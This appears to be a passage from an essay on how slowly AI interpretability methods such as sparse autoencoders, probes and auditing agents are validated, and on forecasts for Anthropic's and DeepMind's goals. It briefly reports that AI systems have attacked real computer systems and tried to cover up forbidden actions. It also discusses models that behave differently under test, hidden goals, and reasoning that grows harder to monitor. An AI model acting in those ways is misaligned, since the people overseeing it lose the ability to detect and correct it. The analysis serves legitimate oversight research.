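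It is also unclear what counts as a serious check. The 2021 study of neuron labels used an ordinary trained network, with no known correct answers to check the labels against. Under a stricter standard, the first serious check might be the 2025 study that applied automated labels to SAE latents from random networks, which makes the interval ten years. But if the method began with OpenAI's automated labels in 2023, critics published error rates for it that same year.

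The newest method in the table has the shortest interval, but this is weak evidence that checks are arriving faster. A method from 2023 could not have had an interval of more than three years by the end of 2026, and a method from the same year that will go unchecked until 2030 isn't in the table. A fair comparison would take every method proposed in a given year and count how many faced a serious check within four years.

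Validation also takes more than a first check. Eight years after the scrambled-weights test for saliency maps was introduced, researchers still disagree about what passing it proves.

### Anthropic's goal for 2027

Amodei announced in 2025 that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This goal is presumably less demanding than a true "MRI for AI", which he bet would take five to ten years.

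He was optimistic because recent progress had been fast. A year earlier, researchers could neither trace the steps of a model's reasoning nor identify millions of concepts inside it, and now they could do some of both. They had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, they had found about 3% at most. They had also traced only a few of the millions of circuits they expected to exist.

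Later tests of SAEs showed that the number of features was a poor measure of progress. Training a larger dictionary adds latents whether or not they correspond to anything the model represents, so a dictionary with 30 million latents can capture fewer than 30 million things that the model represents.

In an update to its safety roadmap on 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported that interpretability methods had become an important part of how it assesses the alignment of its models. That is progress towards the fifth mark, but using a method in an assessment doesn't show that the method detects most problems.

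The public evidence on detection is less encouraging. In the group of AuditBench models where tools that read or steer activations helped most, an agent with such a tool found the behaviour researchers had planted just under half the time (46.9%). The agent ran on a fairly small model, and a better one might do more with the same tools. For unplanted behaviours in Gemma and Qwen, tools that read activations did not improve predictions.

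Checking whether an audit detects "most model problems" also requires a total number of problems to compare against. One way to get it would be to wait until other people had discovered, say, ten problems in a released model, then check how many of them the interpretability audit had flagged beforehand. An audit with a 50% chance of catching each problem would catch at least eight of the ten 5.5% of the time, but at least nine only 1.1% of the time, so nine would be better evidence than eight. Anthropic would also have to publish the audit's false alarms, because an audit that flagged everything would catch all ten.

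Even if "by 2027" means the end of that year, Anthropic has only about a year left. By then it may well have tools that its own staff find indispensable, but it seems unlikely to have a detection rate that outsiders can verify.

Some researchers doubt that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful systems, even with more time. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a reply to Amodei's essay, makes this case and criticises a view that its author, Nanda, used to hold. He told 80,000 Hours that he wants a portfolio of different methods, each adding some confidence that a system is safe.

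### Why two leading teams changed their aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that complete reverse-engineering was no longer its main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team was disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own. Models have also become harder to reverse-engineer because they now reason at length, use tools and act over many steps, which most existing techniques handle poorly. When researchers switch off a component, others compensate. The reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) show no sign of disappearing.

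The team's account of its SAE research illustrates how a field can lose time. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. New designs kept improving this score, but nobody knew how to interpret a smaller but nonzero error, or how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful for anything. Looking back, the team felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable.

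The researchers learned much more from tasks with a clear outcome. For example, they had predicted that a probe built on a few SAE latents would perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. They now recommend checking every project against a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal. A team that wants to stop future models from behaving differently under test, for instance, might try to suppress that behaviour in a current model. In a focused project, the team chooses the task early and works on solving it. In an exploratory project, the team follows its curiosity for a limited time, then looks for a task that can validate what it thinks it has found. The researchers also recommend trying the simplest methods first. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the best method was a direction derived from a single pair of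 contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it.

Proxy tasks can also mislead, according to the post. A lie detector that only recognises explicit thoughts like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss every lie that doesn't involve such a thought.

One commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the post objected that people usually can't foresee what a major discovery will be good for. Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its expected benefits within ten years. Another replied that most progress by far comes from small, practical steps. The history of older instruments partly supports both views. Regnault made thermometers reliable through patient comparisons with a clear standard of success, but nobody would have proposed von Laue's 1912 experiment as the quickest way to find the structure of myoglobin. The DeepMind team doesn't ask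 others to stop trying to understand whole networks. It considers this one bet among several and wants to judge it by its results on tasks.

A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now prioritizes research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

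The reasons differ, though, with DeepMind's team emphasising disappointing results and Lindsey emphasising growing need. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less from the written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

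This need pressures developers to use methods before anyone has measured their error rates. Biologists similarly made wide use of the electron microscope while they still believed in mesosomes, apparent structures in bacteria that turned out to be artifacts of sample preparation.

### The case for a sudden acceleration

Cammarata's October 2026 essay on readable neurons led some people to expect much faster progress. In the extracts Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece placed makes the next one easier. If researchers know what most neurons do, the connections between neurons limit what the remaining ones could mean. Larger models also have narrower neurons, which he finds easier to recognise. He therefore suspects that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety. He also suggests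 that this might be most of what researchers need, but calls that step highly speculative.

The jigsaw argument depends on the early labels being right, because wrong labels can also support each other, much as the mesosome and a theory about DNA seemed to support each other. Researchers could test the argument by labelling a network in random order and measuring whether later labels take less time and predict activations on new text more accurately, as they should if knowledge compounds.

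IBTimes UK reported that Nanda did not consider the essay a major update. Even Dean Ball, one of its most enthusiastic supporters, writes in Hyperdimensional that interpretability is "very far from being solved". He compares neural networks to steam engines, which people built and ran for a long time before they understood why they worked. Studying those engines eventually produced thermodynamics, so the comparison gives reason to hope that people will come to understand neural networks, but not that they will do so early.

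### What AI agents speed up

Interpretability researchers have full access to the networks they study, can repeat experiments exactly, and can also work quickly. A test that would take months in biology may take an afternoon on a computer, and researchers increasingly don't have to run it themselves. *A Pragmatic Vision* says AI agents can now carry out some investigations, and counts this among the field's successes.

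Evaluations have already become much larger. Anthropic's first auditing game produced four results, one from each human team. For each tool in AuditBench, an agent investigated 56 models 16 times each, producing 896 results. The larger number of results made it possible to see that some plausible tools made the agent perform worse.

Agents can also be fast at finding flaws. In the same roadmap update, Anthropic compares an automated system with participants in its bug bounty programme. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the participants took weeks to months.

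But a bug bounty suits agents unusually well because anyone can check whether an attack works, and there is no such test for an explanation of a deployed model. Agents can propose thousands of explanations and run an intervention for each, but this won't reduce researchers' uncertainty if the intervention can't distinguish the right explanation from a wrong one. Even in Pando, where researchers knew the right answers, a coding agent gained very little from a long search for a better method.

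Faster search can make a weak measure more misleading. On one version of an SAE test that Chanin audited, repeated runs on the same SAE had a standard deviation of 0.022. Someone who tries four equally good designs and reports the best will typically overstate its score by about 0.023. An agent that tries 100 will typically overstate it by about 0.055, and the result will look like a breakthrough. Better SAEs also tended to score lower on this version, so an agent searching for higher scores could make SAEs worse.

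Agents help least with the steps that still need people. In a hypothetical project, analysis takes 80% of the time, and gaining access to a model, agreeing on a fair test and waiting for another group to repeat it take the other 20%. If agents make the analysis ten times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, making it about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the analysis took no time, the other steps would limit the project to five times its original speed.

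### What slows validation down

Researchers have to retrain probes and SAEs for each new model and measure again how accurate each method is. If validating a tool takes nine months and a developer replaces its main model every six months, the published error rates will always describe a model that few people still use.

New models also do things that older ones couldn't. Researchers developed many of their methods on GPT-2 small, which completes short sentences. Investigators now want to know why an agent, after hours of work, attacked a real company's computers. Researchers have no collection of small networks with known mechanisms for behaviour like that.

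The decline of readable reasoning also makes validation harder. When a model writes down its reasoning, researchers can compare it with a tool's reading of the activations. Written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, but its errors differ from those of a probe. As models write down less, researchers need the tools more but lose one of the few independent ways to check them.

In June 2026, Horvitz and West warned that the understanding of AI lags behind its capabilities. Barez and colleagues call this the interpretability gap and think it may widen as models grow. The gap can widen even while interpretability improves. Researchers may understand today's models better than anyone understood GPT-2 in 2019, but still understand a smaller share of what today's models do.

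### What history allows us to predict

By the end of 2026, saliency maps had been around for 13 years, probes and neuron labels for about 11, circuits for 6, and language-model SAEs for 3. None of these methods has earned general trust yet, so these figures are minimum delays. They are well within the range for older instruments, which took between a few years and two and a half centuries to earn that trust.

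Amodei's bet on an MRI for AI by 2030 to 2035 is therefore roughly consistent with the history of earlier instruments. He dates the early era of mechanistic interpretability from 2014, which would make the total delay 16 to 21 years, somewhat shorter than the electron microscope's 25. But the comparison includes only instruments that succeeded, so it shows only that such a date is possible. Unlike the users of those instruments, interpretability researchers have automated analysts and exact copies of the models they study, but developers redesign those models several times a year. Nobody knows whether these differences will speed up or slow down progress overall.

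The record is more useful for predicting the order of events than their dates. Crystallographers could trust their method for table salt decades before they could use it for proteins. Researchers will probably also come to trust interpretability one claim at a time, starting with the claims that are easiest to check, such as that a probe recognises a known kind of misuse in new conversations. Trust in the claim that a model has no hidden goals should come much later, because it requires knowing how often the methods miss goals that nobody planted.

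We should also expect the next popular method to have a serious flaw that early users overlook. All five methods in the table of intervals did, though a method without flaws would have been less likely to attract a well-known criticism. Such flaws are most likely to go unnoticed where there are no known answers to check results against, as with Gmelin's frozen mercury. In interpretability, these cases are the newest models and the rarest behaviours.

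Forecasting when interpretability methods will mature would require developers to publish how many confirmed problems their internal tools caught, how many they missed, and how many false alarms they raised in each of several successive models. Outsiders could then see whether the tools were improving faster than the models were changing.
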